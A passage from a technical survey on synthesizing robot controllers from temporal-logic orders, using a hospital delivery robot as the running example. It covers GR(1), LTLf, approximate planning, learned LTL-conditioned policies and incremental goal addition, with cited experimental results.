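Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difference with two players who must each raise a number at every step. The environment's number can go up to 10 and the agent's only up to 5, so both will eventually break their rules. The agent wins under the ordinary reading, because the environment's failure makes the implication true, but loses under the strict reading, because it fails first. Any strategy that works under the strict reading also works under the ordinary one, but the ordinary reading also lets an agent succeed by making an assumption fail. The algorithm can handle both readings, because adding two variables turns the ordinary reading into a GR(1) game.

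The strict reading doesn't always protect the theatre. Suppose the hospital adds a step rule for the environment, such as "the door never opens while the alarm is ringing". If the door ever opens during an alarm, the robot no longer has to obey any of its own step rules, including ¬inTheatre. To prevent this, the hospital can record the breach in an extra variable and assume only that "no breach so far" is true infinitely often. The robot then no longer has to meet its recurring goals after a breach, but it must still obey its step rules.

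### How the algorithm works

A state of the game is one setting of all the variables. The algorithm repeatedly applies one operation, which Piterman calls the control predecessor. Given a set of states W, this operation returns force(W), the set of states from which the robot can ensure that the next state is in W, whatever the environment does.

For each recurring goal Kⱼ, the algorithm computes

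Zⱼ = μY ⋁ᵢ νX [(Kⱼ ∧ force(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ force(Y) ∨ (¬Jᵢ ∧ force(X))].

μ means "start with the empty set and add states until nothing changes", ν means "start with all states and remove states until nothing changes", and ⋁ᵢ combines the results for all the assumptions. The algorithm computes the sets Z the same way as a ν, and after the last goal it returns to the first.

| Layer | Change | What it finds |
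|---|---|---|
| X, innermost | Shrinks | States from which the robot can either make progress or stay forever where assumption Jᵢ is false |
| Y, middle | Grows | States from which the robot reaches the current goal after finitely many stages of progress, unless an assumption fails for good |
| Z, outermost | Shrinks | States from which it can reach the current goal and then continue to the next one, forever |

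For the goal "visited", Y is empty in the first round. The innermost layer keeps every state in which the robot has already visited ward B, and every state in which it has not but the door is shut. From one of these shut-door states, either the door opens at the next step and the robot enters, or the door stays shut and the robot is in the same situation as before. If the door stays shut forever, the assumption GF doorOpen is false and the robot is not required to visit the ward. The second round adds the states in which the door is open and the robot has not yet visited. The set now contains every state, including the corridor, which did not qualify when the order was F atB without any assumption.

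To extract a strategy, the algorithm saves the sets from every round, and the robot uses a counter to track its current goal. When that goal is true, the counter advances to the next goal. Otherwise the robot moves to a state from an earlier round if it can, and if it can't, it stays in a set where some assumption is false. The delivery robot therefore waits for the door to open and enters ward B. If ward A calls while it is there, it leaves the next time the door is open and drives to A. Whenever the current goal is true, any move within the winning region is allowed, so whether an idle robot parks or wanders has to be decided some other way.

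### Polynomial in what?

Bloem and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most on the order of m × n × N² applications of "force", where m is the number of recurring assumptions, n the number of recurring goals and N the number of game states. It achieves this bound by starting each computation with sets from earlier ones, while a straightforward version needs N³. In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) still cite the cubic figure for the original algorithm and note that the number of states is exponential in the number of variables.

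The delivery robot needs two bits for the environment variables, two for the four places, and two for the extra variables, which gives 64 states and a bound of about 8,000 applications. Ten more yes-or-no variables would raise the number of states to 65,536 and the bound to about 8.6 billion. Programs usually do much better than the bound, because they store sets of states compactly and apply "force" to a whole set at once.

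GR(1) avoids the second exponential because whoever writes the formula supplies the automata as extra variables. "Pending" and its update rule, for example, are a two-state automaton for the standing task. But the number of variables can blow up instead. The earlier order about remembering trolley tags can be written in GR(1), but a strategy for ten-bit tags needs 2^1024 states, so the formula would need about a thousand extra variables.

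Bloem and colleagues tested the method on a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared communication channel. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size barely depended on the number of devices. Computers are faster now, but such rapid growth in synthesis time would still be a problem for a hospital that keeps adding wards.

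In the experiment, finding the winning region took only a small fraction of the time, and constructing the strategy took most of it. A robot could therefore tell the nurse fairly early whether it accepts an order, though it might still need a while to start. The wording also mattered, since adding one variable that summarized several others made the synthesis considerably faster.

### How many everyday orders fit?

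Researchers had long claimed that GR(1) covers most specifications people write. Maoz and Ringert tested this in *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns*, using 55 patterns that Dwyer and colleagues had collected from industrial and academic specifications. Each pattern is a phrase with blanks, such as "p leads to q" or "p occurs between q and r". Maoz and Ringert translated 52 patterns into GR(1), with at most three extra variables each, and proved that their method cannot express the other three. The standing task is an instance of "p leads to q" and needs one extra variable.

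The translation can be slow, but it only has to happen once per pattern. After that, a program fills in the blanks of a stored template, which takes constant time. The three missing patterns are also rare. Among the 555 pattern uses in Dwyer and colleagues' survey, one of the three appeared once and the other two never did.

Patterns can also be combined with "and" and "or", and 41 of them can be negated. These combinations cover both the reading that suspended ward A's calls until the nurse released the robot, F released → G(callA → F atA), and the strictest reading, which joins all the standing tasks and the new order with "and". Each task of the form "answer every call from this ward" adds one variable and one goal. Twenty such tasks multiply the number of states by about a million.

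These results may overstate how well GR(1) would suit a nurse. As Maoz and Ringert note, the patterns come from specifications written for model checking, and people might write different specifications for synthesis. Spoken orders could differ even more, since none of the specifications in Dwyer and colleagues' survey were instructions given to a robot.

Some robots take orders in GR(1). *Timing Semantics for Abstraction and Execution of Synthesized High-Level Robot Control*, by Raman, Piterman and colleagues, describes LTLMoP, a toolkit that turns a restricted kind of English into GR(1) and then into a robot controller. In one example, a robot has to keep visiting a second room, turn on its camera when it senses a person, and leave it on afterward. If no controller exists, LTLMoP gives the user a reason. Maoz and Ringert used patterns to specify a Lego forklift that delivers cargo forever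 and stops for obstacles. The forklift could not guarantee any deliveries if obstacles kept appearing, so Maoz and Ringert assumed that obstacles would block it at most twice between stations. Their patterns added six variables in total.

A GR(1) controller is correct only if the game describes the robot accurately. The simplest version of LTLMoP treats all actions as instantaneous, as the delivery robot's floor plan does. But a real robot can turn on a camera much faster than it can walk to another room, and the environment may change while it walks. Raman and colleagues compare several ways to account for this in the synthesis, which require different amounts of computation.

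### "Go to ward B and stay there"

The order FG atB means that from some point on, the robot is always in ward B. GR(1) does not allow this as a goal for the agent, because every goal must have the form GF. If it is the only goal, it can be written as the equivalent formula GF ¬atB → GF false, which makes "the robot is outside B infinitely often" an assumption and gives the robot an impossible goal. This fails if the robot has another recurring goal, because the robot would have to meet the impossible goal along with it.

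The usual remedy is to give the robot a new variable, "settled", that marks its decision to stay in ward B. Once "settled" is true, it must stay true and the robot must stay in ward B. The recurring goal is then GF settled. Any strategy that achieves this goal under that rule also satisfies FG atB.

The converse is false. Suppose an alarm forces the robot out of ward B and can ring at most once. The robot can always satisfy FG atB by staying in ward B and going back if the alarm forces it out. The new version also requires it to choose when to settle. As with the earlier door that may shut once, if the robot settles before the alarm, it may be forced out, and if it waits for the alarm, it may wait forever. The robot therefore refuses an order it could always carry out. Some newer algorithms accept FG goals directly and stay close to the speed of GR(1) when there are only a few such goals.

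### Other restricted languages

Several other languages make synthesis easier, but most change what a person can ask for. The standing task shows how.

| Language | "Answer every call from ward A" |
|---|---|
| GR(1) | Expressible with one extra variable |
| GXU | Expressible directly |
| Safety LTL with deadlines | Expressible only with a fixed deadline |
| LTLf | Covers only the calls that come before the task ends |
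| Obligations | Not expressible |

Safety LTL has no open-ended "eventually". *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) adds operators such as "within n steps". Ordinary LTL needs about a thousand nested "next" operators to express a deadline of 1,000 steps. Heim and Dimitrova's method instead keeps the deadline as a number and adds a countdown timer to the game. They report that it outperformed the leading synthesis tools on specifications with large deadlines.

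GXU consists of rules such as "when T happens, do A until R". *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (Ye and Ruess, 2024) argues that GXU is more expressive than GR(1) and that an algorithm can decide realizability in time cubic in the length of the specification. As stated, this would prove that P = NP. GXU allows rules of the form Gφ, where φ is any propositional formula. If φ mentions only propositions that the agent controls, Gφ is realizable exactly when φ is satisfiable, and deciding satisfiability is NP-complete. The method may still be fast on typical rules for industrial controllers, but the cubic bound is unreliable. GR(1) allows rules of the same form, and the objection doesn't apply to its polynomial bound only because that bound is in terms of the number of game states rather than the length of the formula.

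LTLf is the natural choice for tasks that end. Its worst case is as bad as LTL's, and *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) confirms this for twelve combinations of tasks and assumptions. But the paper also reports that making the automata deterministic often causes only polynomial growth in practice. For the patterns in DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, the deterministic automata are always of polynomial size.

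Aminof and colleagues also mention a variant that describes a task by looking back from its end. Instead of "collect the linen and then take it to ward B", one writes "the robot is at ward B, and it collected the linen earlier". This variant can express the same tasks as LTLf, but synthesis for it is only EXPTIME-complete. However, no program can always convert LTLf into the backward-looking form in polynomial time, because LTLf synthesis would then be in EXPTIME too, which is impossible.

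In *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026) apply the LTLf techniques to runs that never end. Their language can require that some finite prefix of the run satisfies an LTLf formula, or that every finite prefix does, and can combine these requirements freely. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but in their experiments synthesis was about as fast as for LTLf. They count 25 of the 55 patterns as obligations, while Duret-Lutz and colleagues counted 40. By either count, obligations cover fewer patterns than GR(1).

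None of these results measures how much faster GR(1) is than full LTL synthesis on the same orders. That comparison matters more than it did in 2006 because full LTL tools such as ltlsynt now solve many specifications within seconds.

### Should people give orders only in such a language?

A hospital could require every order to use one of the 52 patterns. The robot would then never have to do the doubly exponential translation, and hospital staff would choose from familiar phrases. Bloem and colleagues found, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that such specifications can be quite readable. They sent theirs to the help desk of the company that designed the communication channel, and the staff there quickly found errors in it, although they had no experience with formal methods.

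The difficulty is that an order may fit the language only after someone has changed its meaning. Some changes are safer than others.

| What the nurse meant | What the language allows | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually stay in ward B forever | Settle at some step and stay from then on | Stronger |
| Answer every call from ward A | Answer every call within ten steps | Stronger |
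| Answer every call from ward A | If ward A ever calls, visit it at least once | Weaker |

If the new formula is stronger than the original, a robot that satisfies it also satisfies the original, and the only risk is that the robot refuses an order it could have obeyed. A weaker formula is worse because the robot may accept the order but not carry it out. The last row follows an example by De Giacomo and colleagues in which the robot must reach a goal when a trigger occurs, but reaching the goal before the trigger also counts. A robot could therefore visit ward A on its first morning and ignore every later call.

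A program can check which case applies if the original instruction is also a formula. The restricted formula is at least as strong as the original if no trace satisfies it and violates the original. Whether such a trace exists is a satisfiability question, so it can be decided in PSPACE. Maoz and Ringert did a similar check on their templates with a model checker and found three wrong templates, which they traced to a bug in a translation program. Because the templates are reusable, one check of a template covers every later use of it.

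No program can make this comparison if the original is only in the nurse's head. Heim and Dimitrova give the example of an office door that must be locked at night and unlocked otherwise, and must eventually open if there is a fire. This specification is realizable, but if a fire breaks out at night, the door opens only in the morning. Bloem and colleagues say that in their experience mistakes are immediately apparent, because the specification becomes unrealizable or the system behaves nonsensically, but the office door would seem to work correctly until the first fire at night.

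Giving examples instead of formulas doesn't remove the problem. Kouteili and colleagues built a program that learns a GR(1) formula from traces labelled good or bad. For 60 specifications that were already in GR(1), it found a realizable formula every time, in about ten minutes total. A program that searched all of LTL, with the same limit of three minutes per specification, found formulas for only 33 and took almost two hours. So a restricted language makes instructions easier to learn as well as to check. But each formula only had to fit 40 short traces, which many different formulas can do. For specifications outside GR(1), every formula the general program learned was either unrealizable or so trivial that a strategy with one state satisfied it.

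The person who gave the order therefore has to do the last check, and probably needs to see behaviour instead of a formula. Typical runs would not have revealed the problem with the office door. A better test would be for the program to find a run in which the door opens as late after a fire as the specification allows, and show it to the person who gave the order.

Allowing only these patterns also seems unnecessary. The robot can use templates for routine orders and pass the rest to a full LTL solver with a time limit. An order that doesn't fit any template then takes longer to check and may get no answer, but nobody has to replace it with a different order just to make checking faster.

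## What does approximate compliance give up?

When a full LTL solver times out, the robot can approximate. It can replace the order with a similar formula that is easier to check, and determine exactly whether it can obey that formula. Or it can keep the order and accept a plan that satisfies only part of it, or that satisfies all of it only most of the time.

### Replacing the order with an easier one

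Any strategy that realizes a formula stronger than the order also realizes the order. If a weaker formula is unrealizable, so is the order.

| | If it is realizable | If it is unrealizable |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger formula | The robot can accept the order | No conclusion |
| Weaker formula | No conclusion | The robot can refuse the order |

Suppose the robot has to answer calls from both wards and the door of ward B is permanently open. "Answer every call by the next step" is stronger than "answer every call eventually", and it is easier to check because it is a safety formula. The alternating strategy from earlier guarantees the stronger requirement, so the robot can accept the original order.

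Weakening a formula can give a reliable "no". Suppose a robot is ordered to stay in ward B until released, and also has a standing task of answering calls from ward A. We can weaken the standing task to cover only a call at the first step, callA → F atA. If that call comes and nobody ever releases the robot, it still cannot do both, so the full combination is unrealizable and the robot doesn't have to consider later calls. Leaving out a task also weakens the formula, so a conflict between any two tasks shows that the whole set is unrealizable.

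Sometimes neither the stronger nor the weaker formula settles whether an order is realizable. Suppose the robot starts in ward A and must answer calls from both wards, on the assumption that the door keeps reopening, GF doorOpen. Requiring an answer within ten steps gives a stronger formula, which is unrealizable because the door may stay shut for eleven. Ignoring ward A's calls gives a weaker formula, which is realizable because the robot can wait for the door, enter ward B and stay there. The full order is realizable, since the robot can change wards each time the door opens.

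If the assumption is instead F doorOpen, the door might open only once. Both approximations give the same results as before, but the correct answer is now no, because the door might jam with the robot on one side while the ward on the other side calls.

Longer deadlines would not help in the first case, because the door can stay shut for longer than any deadline. Filiot and colleagues' cap on rejecting visits strengthens this order better. With a suitable automaton, it limits how many times the door opens while a call is waiting, no matter how many steps pass.

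### Plans that come close

*This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) presents a planner for orders that a robot cannot fully carry out. In one example, a user tells a robot to stay off the carpets until it reaches the slippers, but every route to the slippers crosses a carpet. The user has set a penalty of 1 for crossing a carpet and 10 for failing to reach the slippers, so the robot crosses one carpet rather than staying put.

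The planner compares the robot's trace w with every trace v of the same length that satisfies the order φ. Where they disagree about a proposition p, it charges p's cost, c(p). The "distance to satisfaction" is the total charge for the closest such v:

D(w, φ) = min over v of Σᵢ Σ c(p), where the inner sum covers the propositions that differ at step i.

The planner minimizes D, which is 0 if the robot obeys the order. A variant counts only the difference with the largest penalty at each step, which suits tasks that depend on each other. The algorithm finds the best plan by combining the order's automaton with a map and searching for the path with the lowest penalty. This takes time polynomial in the size of the combined graph, but the automaton alone may be enormous.

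In a simulation, a robot had to visit five regions in order, but two were behind closed doors. It visited the other three. Planning took 4 seconds on average when the robot knew about the doors in advance, and 23 seconds when it discovered them on the way and had to replan.

Lahijanian and colleagues describe another method, from 2013, that splits the order into fragments, has the user rank them, and looks for the strategy that violates the ranking least. *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications* (2021) presents a method that lets users set a penalty for deleting a task or substituting another, and can weigh these changes against missed deadlines.

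The plan with the lowest total penalty may still be a bad one. If entering the operating theatre carries a penalty of 5 and missing a delivery carries 10, a robot that must do one or the other will drive through the theatre, so safety rules have to be kept out of the total. Lahijanian and colleagues also count consecutive identical steps as one, so an hour on the carpet adds no more penalty than a quick crossing. Their method covers only orders that a finite run can complete, which excludes the standing task, and it assumes that the surroundings do not change. The algorithm with hard and soft formulas described earlier does optimize against an opponent, but it solves a harder problem.

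### Orders with several possible meanings

The robot may also be unsure which formula the nurse meant. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, start from a list of candidate formulas with a probability P(φ) for each. A trace gets a score s(φ) of +1 if it satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't. They compare four objectives.

| Objective | What the robot maximizes |
|---|---|
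| Most likely | s(φ) for the most probable formula only |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s(φ) over all candidates |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) s(φ) over all candidates |
| Chance-constrained | Σ P(φ) s(φ) over the most probable candidates, taking enough of them to reach a total probability of 1 − δ |

The choice between maximum coverage and minimum regret matters most when the candidate formulas conflict. In one example, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the agent from visiting a place that a third, with probability 0.8, requires it to visit. An agent using maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas, while one using minimum regret satisfies the probable one.

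Shah and colleagues also had a robot arm set a dinner table with eight objects, using 25 candidate formulas inferred from 30 human demonstrations. The correct formula was only the fourth most probable.

| Objective | Formulas used | Automaton states | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 |
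| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 |

The most probable formula lacked a rule about what order to stack the dishes in, so a robot that used only that formula broke the rule in half its runs. Using three formulas prevented almost all of these violations, even though none of the three was the correct formula. Presumably one of the other two contained the missing rule.

This is encouraging for a robot with little time, because it can ignore most of the unlikely candidates. But the scores don't reflect how bad each mistake would be. A 5% chance that the nurse's order includes bringing a patient's medicine gets 5% of the weight, however much the patient needs the medicine.

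### Policies that take the order as input

Another way to save time is to train a neural network in advance on many random orders. The network then takes a new order as input and chooses actions without further training. Researchers call the resulting rule for choosing actions a policy.

LTL2Action, the 2021 system by Vaezipoor and colleagues, keeps track of what remains to be done by rewriting the order after every step. The main rules are:

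- a proposition becomes "true" or "false", depending on what has just happened;
- X φ becomes φ;
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten versions of φ and ψ.

For example, F(atA ∧ F atB) stays the same until the robot reaches ward A, then becomes F atB, and becomes "true" when the robot reaches ward B. If ward A calls while the robot is elsewhere, the standing task becomes F atA ∧ G(callA → F atA), where the first F atA records the unanswered call. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that the best policy using only the current state and the remaining formula does as well as the best one that uses the whole history.

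Reading the whole formula also prevents short-sighted choices. In one example, two rooms each contain a blue square, but only one contains a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. An agent told to visit blue and then green will choose the wrong room half the time if it considers only the blue square at first.

LTL2Action gets no useful training signal from orders such as GF doorOpen. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) overcame this by translating the order into a Büchi automaton and listing the paths from the current automaton state to a loop through an accepting state. Each path gives a sequence of things to make true and things to avoid in the meantime. A trained network estimates which sequence the agent can best complete, and the agent follows that one. On 16 orders that a finite run can complete, DeepLTL's success rate averaged 96%, compared with 61% for LTL2Action.

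Listing all the paths is slow for complicated instructions. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) introduced SemLTL in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. SemLTL builds automaton states only as the agent reaches them and labels each state with the formulas that still matter. The network uses features of these labels to choose an action. The researchers tested all three systems in a grid of letters and in a simulation of a robot moving between coloured zones.

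| Orders | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short orders, grid | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% | 4 |
| Eight reaction rules, grid | 300 | 74% | No action | 100% | 3 |
| Choice of six routes, grid | 1,072 | 12% | No action | 91% | 7 |
| Choice of three routes, zones | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% | 5 |
| Choice of eight routes, zones | 1,162 | 39% | No action | 79% | 7 |

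"No action" means DeepLTL had not chosen its first action after ten minutes. The number of states does not fully explain this, since DeepLTL also timed out on a family of orders whose automata averaged only 38 states. SemLTL kept working on the largest orders, but in the zones it failed at about one in five of them.

### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate describes how a policy performs in conditions like those of the test. Suppose the door of ward B jams permanently once in every 10,000 visits, just after the robot goes in. A policy that ignores this risk can visit ward B and still answer ward A afterwards in 99.99% of runs. These experiments used 2,500 runs to measure each success rate for a single order, and a test of that size would probably show no failures. The same policy fails every time against an opponent that controls the door.

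A hospital might reasonably accept 99.99% compliance, because no opponent controls its door. But the published rates are weak evidence of how well a policy would work there. In the letter grid and the coloured zones, events happen when the agent enters a particular place, whereas a call from ward A can come whatever the robot does. SemLTL's speed depends on building only the few states that come up in a run, but a guarantee would have to cover every state that an opponent could force.

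These policies also lack a reliable way to refuse. One of SemLTL's features measures how close a formula is to being satisfied. It treats the formula's temporal parts as independent and calculates the share of true/false combinations that satisfy it. "Visit ward B and never visit ward B" (F atB ∧ G ¬atB) scores 0.25, the same as "visit both wards". A robot that relied on the policy alone would start on the impossible order.

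An agent can also be counted as successful after violating its instruction. León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (*In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, 2021) trained agents on orders such as "avoid grass until you reach an axe". They penalized violations but could still count an order as satisfied after one, because they judged satisfaction only on the part of the run after the last violation. By this standard, a robot told to stay in the corridor until the door opens could leave, come back and still succeed.

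Even the training objective may reward something other than compliance. DeepLTL maximizes the expected sum of γᵗ over the steps t at which the automaton is in an accepting state, with γ below 1. Earlier visits add more to this sum, so the agent may prefer a fast route to a slower one that is slightly more likely to satisfy the order. For orders that never end, Jackermeier and Abate report how often the agent reaches an accepting state in a limited run, instead of a success rate.

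### What trial and error cannot guarantee

More training would not remove the uncertainty. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, considered learning algorithms that, in every environment, find a policy within ε of the best success probability, with confidence at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that such an algorithm exists only for formulas whose truth can always be decided within a fixed number of steps.

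Their argument works for the order F atB. Suppose ward B's door has two identical buttons. Each press of one button has a probability p of letting the robot in, and each press of the other has a probability p of locking it out for good. Otherwise nothing happens. A robot that knew the right button could keep pressing it and would get in with probability 1. A robot that has seen neither outcome can only guess. Even if it can restart after being locked out during training, it needs at least

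log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 161 samples for p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of samples is enough for every door.

A deadline removes this difficulty. If the robot must get in within ten presses, even the right button works with probability at most 10p, so the choice of button hardly matters when p is tiny. Meeting the deadline also satisfies F atB, so a policy that meets it with probability 0.95 satisfies F atB with at least that probability. However, the robot may learn nothing useful about a door that usually takes twenty presses.

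Yang and colleagues list other ways to avoid the result, such as knowing a minimum for the probabilities in the environment. For example, the guarantee would be possible again if an engineer could promise that the right button works at least 1% of the time.

### Approximating can be as hard as solving

The limit on learning comes from missing information, but approximation can also fail for lack of computing time. Some cognitive scientists defend models that require intractable calculations by saying that the brain only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that the approximation may be intractable too. In their example, finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose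 probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low.

Learned policies can run into the same problem. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) wanted to describe each step of a path through the automaton with the shortest possible Boolean formula. Finding that formula is intractable, so they choose from a set of templates and use a longer formula when none fits.

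Using stronger and weaker formulas does not avoid the difficulty either. Deciding realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, so any version of that method that always finishes within exponential time must leave some orders undecided.

Kwisthout and colleagues explain that approximate algorithms often run fast because people use them on easy inputs, and they recommend identifying what makes those inputs easy. For example, the most probable explanation can be calculated tractably, even exactly, when the network of dependencies is nearly tree-like. The robot's orders or surroundings could be restricted in a similar way, for example to the patterns that GR(1) can express with a few extra variables. If the restriction makes the exact check fast enough, the robot doesn't need to approximate.

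## How can a new instruction be added while the agent acts?

An agent can also save time without approximating by reusing work from earlier instructions. When a nurse gives the hospital robot one more order, the robot has usually already checked most of the combined formula. De Giacomo and colleagues call this problem incremental synthesis and study it for LTLf, the version of LTL for tasks that end.

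### Two goals with different starting points

Suppose the robot has been told to visit ward A and then ward B, F(atA ∧ F atB). It has visited ward A and is back in the corridor when a nurse tells it to visit ward A, F atA. The nurse presumably wants a new visit. If both formulas applied from the start of the run, the earlier visit would satisfy the nurse's order and the robot could ignore it. If both applied only from now on, the robot would have to restart its old order and go back to ward A, even if the nurse had only asked for something from the pharmacy.

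De Giacomo and colleagues therefore apply each goal from the moment it arrived. Let h be the history, meaning the part of the trace that has already happened. A strategy solves the problem if, for every trace τ that it can produce from now on:

- h followed by τ has a finite prefix that satisfies the old goal;
- τ has a finite prefix that satisfies the new goal.

This is the strictest reading described earlier, without a budget. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can switch to the new strategy mid-run and still guarantee the old goal, as long as it followed a winning strategy for that goal until then.

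### Keeping the automata

Translating formulas into deterministic automata is the slowest part of LTLf synthesis, so the algorithm translates each goal only once:

1. When a goal arrives, the agent translates it into a deterministic automaton and stores the result.
2. After every step of the run, the agent moves each stored automaton to its next state.
3. When a new goal arrives, the agent translates that goal alone and combines its automaton with the stored ones. The combination, called a product, tracks all the goals at once.
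4. The agent solves the game on the product. If the starting state is in the winning region, it stores the new automaton and follows the new strategy.

The automaton for the robot's old order has three states: "A to visit, then B", "B to visit" and "done". The one for the new order has two, "A to visit" and "done". Their product has six combinations, but only four can still occur because the robot has already left the first state of the old automaton. To make the game less trivial, we assume the door of ward B is open now but may lock for good once the robot is inside.

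| Old order | New order | Can the robot still guarantee both? |
|---|---|---|
| B to visit | A to visit | Yes, by visiting A first |
| B to visit | Done | Yes, by visiting B |
| Done | A to visit | Not from inside ward B, because the door may lock |
| Done | Done | Both orders are complete |

The old strategy would take the robot straight into ward B, and it might never get out to visit ward A. The new strategy sends it to A first. An agent that finished its old plan before starting on the new order could therefore fail an order it was able to carry out.

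The game also has to include the floor plan and the door. In one benchmark, De Giacomo and colleagues wrote the map into the agent's original goal, so the caching agent translates it only once.

### When does a goal count as achieved?

The algorithm is slightly stricter than the definition. Under the definition, each goal can be satisfied by a different prefix, but the product accepts only at a step where all the goals are satisfied together. The difference doesn't matter for F atA, which stays satisfied after one visit. But suppose the old order is "finish in ward A" and the new order is "finish in ward B". The old order is written F(atA ∧ ¬X true), where ¬X true means that there is no next step. Under the definition, the robot can satisfy both orders by visiting A and then B, because one prefix ends in each ward. The algorithm reports a conflict. Its answer seems better, since the robot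 cannot finish in two places. But the paper's theorem that the algorithm finds a strategy whenever one exists then holds only if the goals must be satisfied at the same step.

Incremental synthesis requires only some prefix of the run to satisfy each goal, so a single step outside the operating theatre would satisfy the permanent rule G ¬inTheatre, even if the agent entered it later. A safety requirement must hold on every prefix. Aminof and colleagues handle both forms with the same automata, products and games, so storing automata should work for safety requirements too.

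The standing task of answering ward A fits neither form. Requiring that some prefix end with no call waiting is too weak, because one such moment would be enough. Requiring this of every prefix is too strong, because the robot would have to answer each call at once. The agent could still store the two-state automaton described earlier, but it would have to solve a harder game.

### Rewriting the old goals

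Another way to keep track of old goals is formula progression, the step-by-step rewriting that LTL2Action uses. When a new goal arrives, the agent uses "and" to combine it with what remains of the old ones, then solves an ordinary synthesis problem. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this gives the same answers as their algorithm. For LTLf, the rewriting rules must also record where the trace may end, so X φ becomes "φ, and the trace does not end here".

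The rewritten formulas can grow. When the robot reaches ward A, the rules literally turn F(atA ∧ F atB) into

F atB ∨ F(atA ∧ F atB).

The right-hand part is redundant, because any trace that satisfies it also satisfies F atB. A program that doesn't detect this redundancy rewrites both parts at the next step. Even with careful simplification, the remaining goal combines parts of the original formula with "and" and "or", and it can need exponentially many terms.

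De Giacomo and colleagues show that translating the exponentially long formula into an automaton does not need a third exponential. The smallest automaton for a formula depends only on which traces satisfy it, not on the formula's length. After the history h, what remains of a goal has the same automaton as the goal itself, except that it starts from the state that h leads to. Some of the original states may then be unreachable, so the smallest automaton is no larger than the original. In the example, the longer formula has the same two-state automaton as F atB.

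A small automaton can still take a long time to build from a long formula. The caching method avoids this by reusing the existing automaton and changing only its starting state.

Incremental synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the goals, like ordinary LTLf synthesis, which is the special case with no history and a trivial new goal. The time grows only polynomially with the length of the history. If the agent moves its automata forward as it acts, it doesn't need to remember the history, and the time to add a new goal doesn't grow with how long the agent has been acting.

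The number of unfinished goals matters much more, because the product multiplies the sizes of their automata. Ten automata with five states each can have 5¹⁰ combinations of states, or nearly ten million. Minimizing the product often reduces this number.

### How long does adding a goal take?

De Giacomo and colleagues compared a tool that stores automata with one that rewrites the goals and translates them again each time. The tools ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, with a limit of one hour for each series of goals. At each time step, the agent performed one action and then received another goal. In PLANTS, the agent has to keep plants alive for longer and longer. In COUNTER, it has to bring a binary counter to a given value, and in REQUESTS, it has to perform a series of actions for each service requested. In TIREWORLD, it drives between locations while its tires may go flat. The number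 after each name gives the size, such as the number of plants or of bits in the counter.

| Series | Goals offered | Added by caching | Added by rewriting | Average seconds per goal, caching | Average seconds per goal, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLANTS-1 | 30 | 30 | 19 | 9.12 | 155.12 |
| PLANTS-10 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 42.09 | 237.39 |
| COUNTER-8 | 30 | 19 | 10 | 14.57 | 41.11 |
| COUNTER-9 and COUNTER-10 | 30 each | 0 | 0 | – | – |
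| REQUESTS-3-4 | 40 | 6 | 6 | 7.09 | 6.43 |
| TIREWORLD-10 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 15.97 | 36.65 |
| All series | 1,230 | 892 | 692 | | |

The averages cover only the goals that both tools added, so they leave out the later, harder ones. On PLANTS-10, caching added the first ten goals in about seven minutes, but only five more in the rest of the hour. The goals in each series also get longer, so the slowdown does not come from their number alone.

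Storing automata doesn't help if the agent can't build them. A nine-bit counter has only 512 values and takes a few lines of code, yet both tools ran out of time while translating its description. On REQUESTS-3-4, both got stuck on the seventh goal. On the larger TIREWORLD maps, they ran out of memory while building the product.

A nurse would probably not wait 42 seconds for the robot to accept an order, and none of these times is an upper limit. But in TIREWORLD the caching tool spent far longer on the first goal, which contained the map, than on some of the later ones. A hospital could process the map before the robot's first shift. De Giacomo and colleagues also mention that turning such a map directly into an automaton avoids one of the two exponentials. A short order to a robot with few unfinished tasks might then take only seconds.

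Another obstacle to real-time use is that the experiments stopped the clock during each computation. In a hospital, the robot's surroundings keep changing while it computes. If it follows its old strategy for nine seconds, it may enter ward B and be locked in, and the nurse's order may no longer be realizable, even if it was when given. When the computation ends, the robot should look up the state it has reached. This takes almost no extra work, because the winning region is computed over all the states that the product can reach, and the robot can also advance the new goal's automaton through the steps taken in the meantime.

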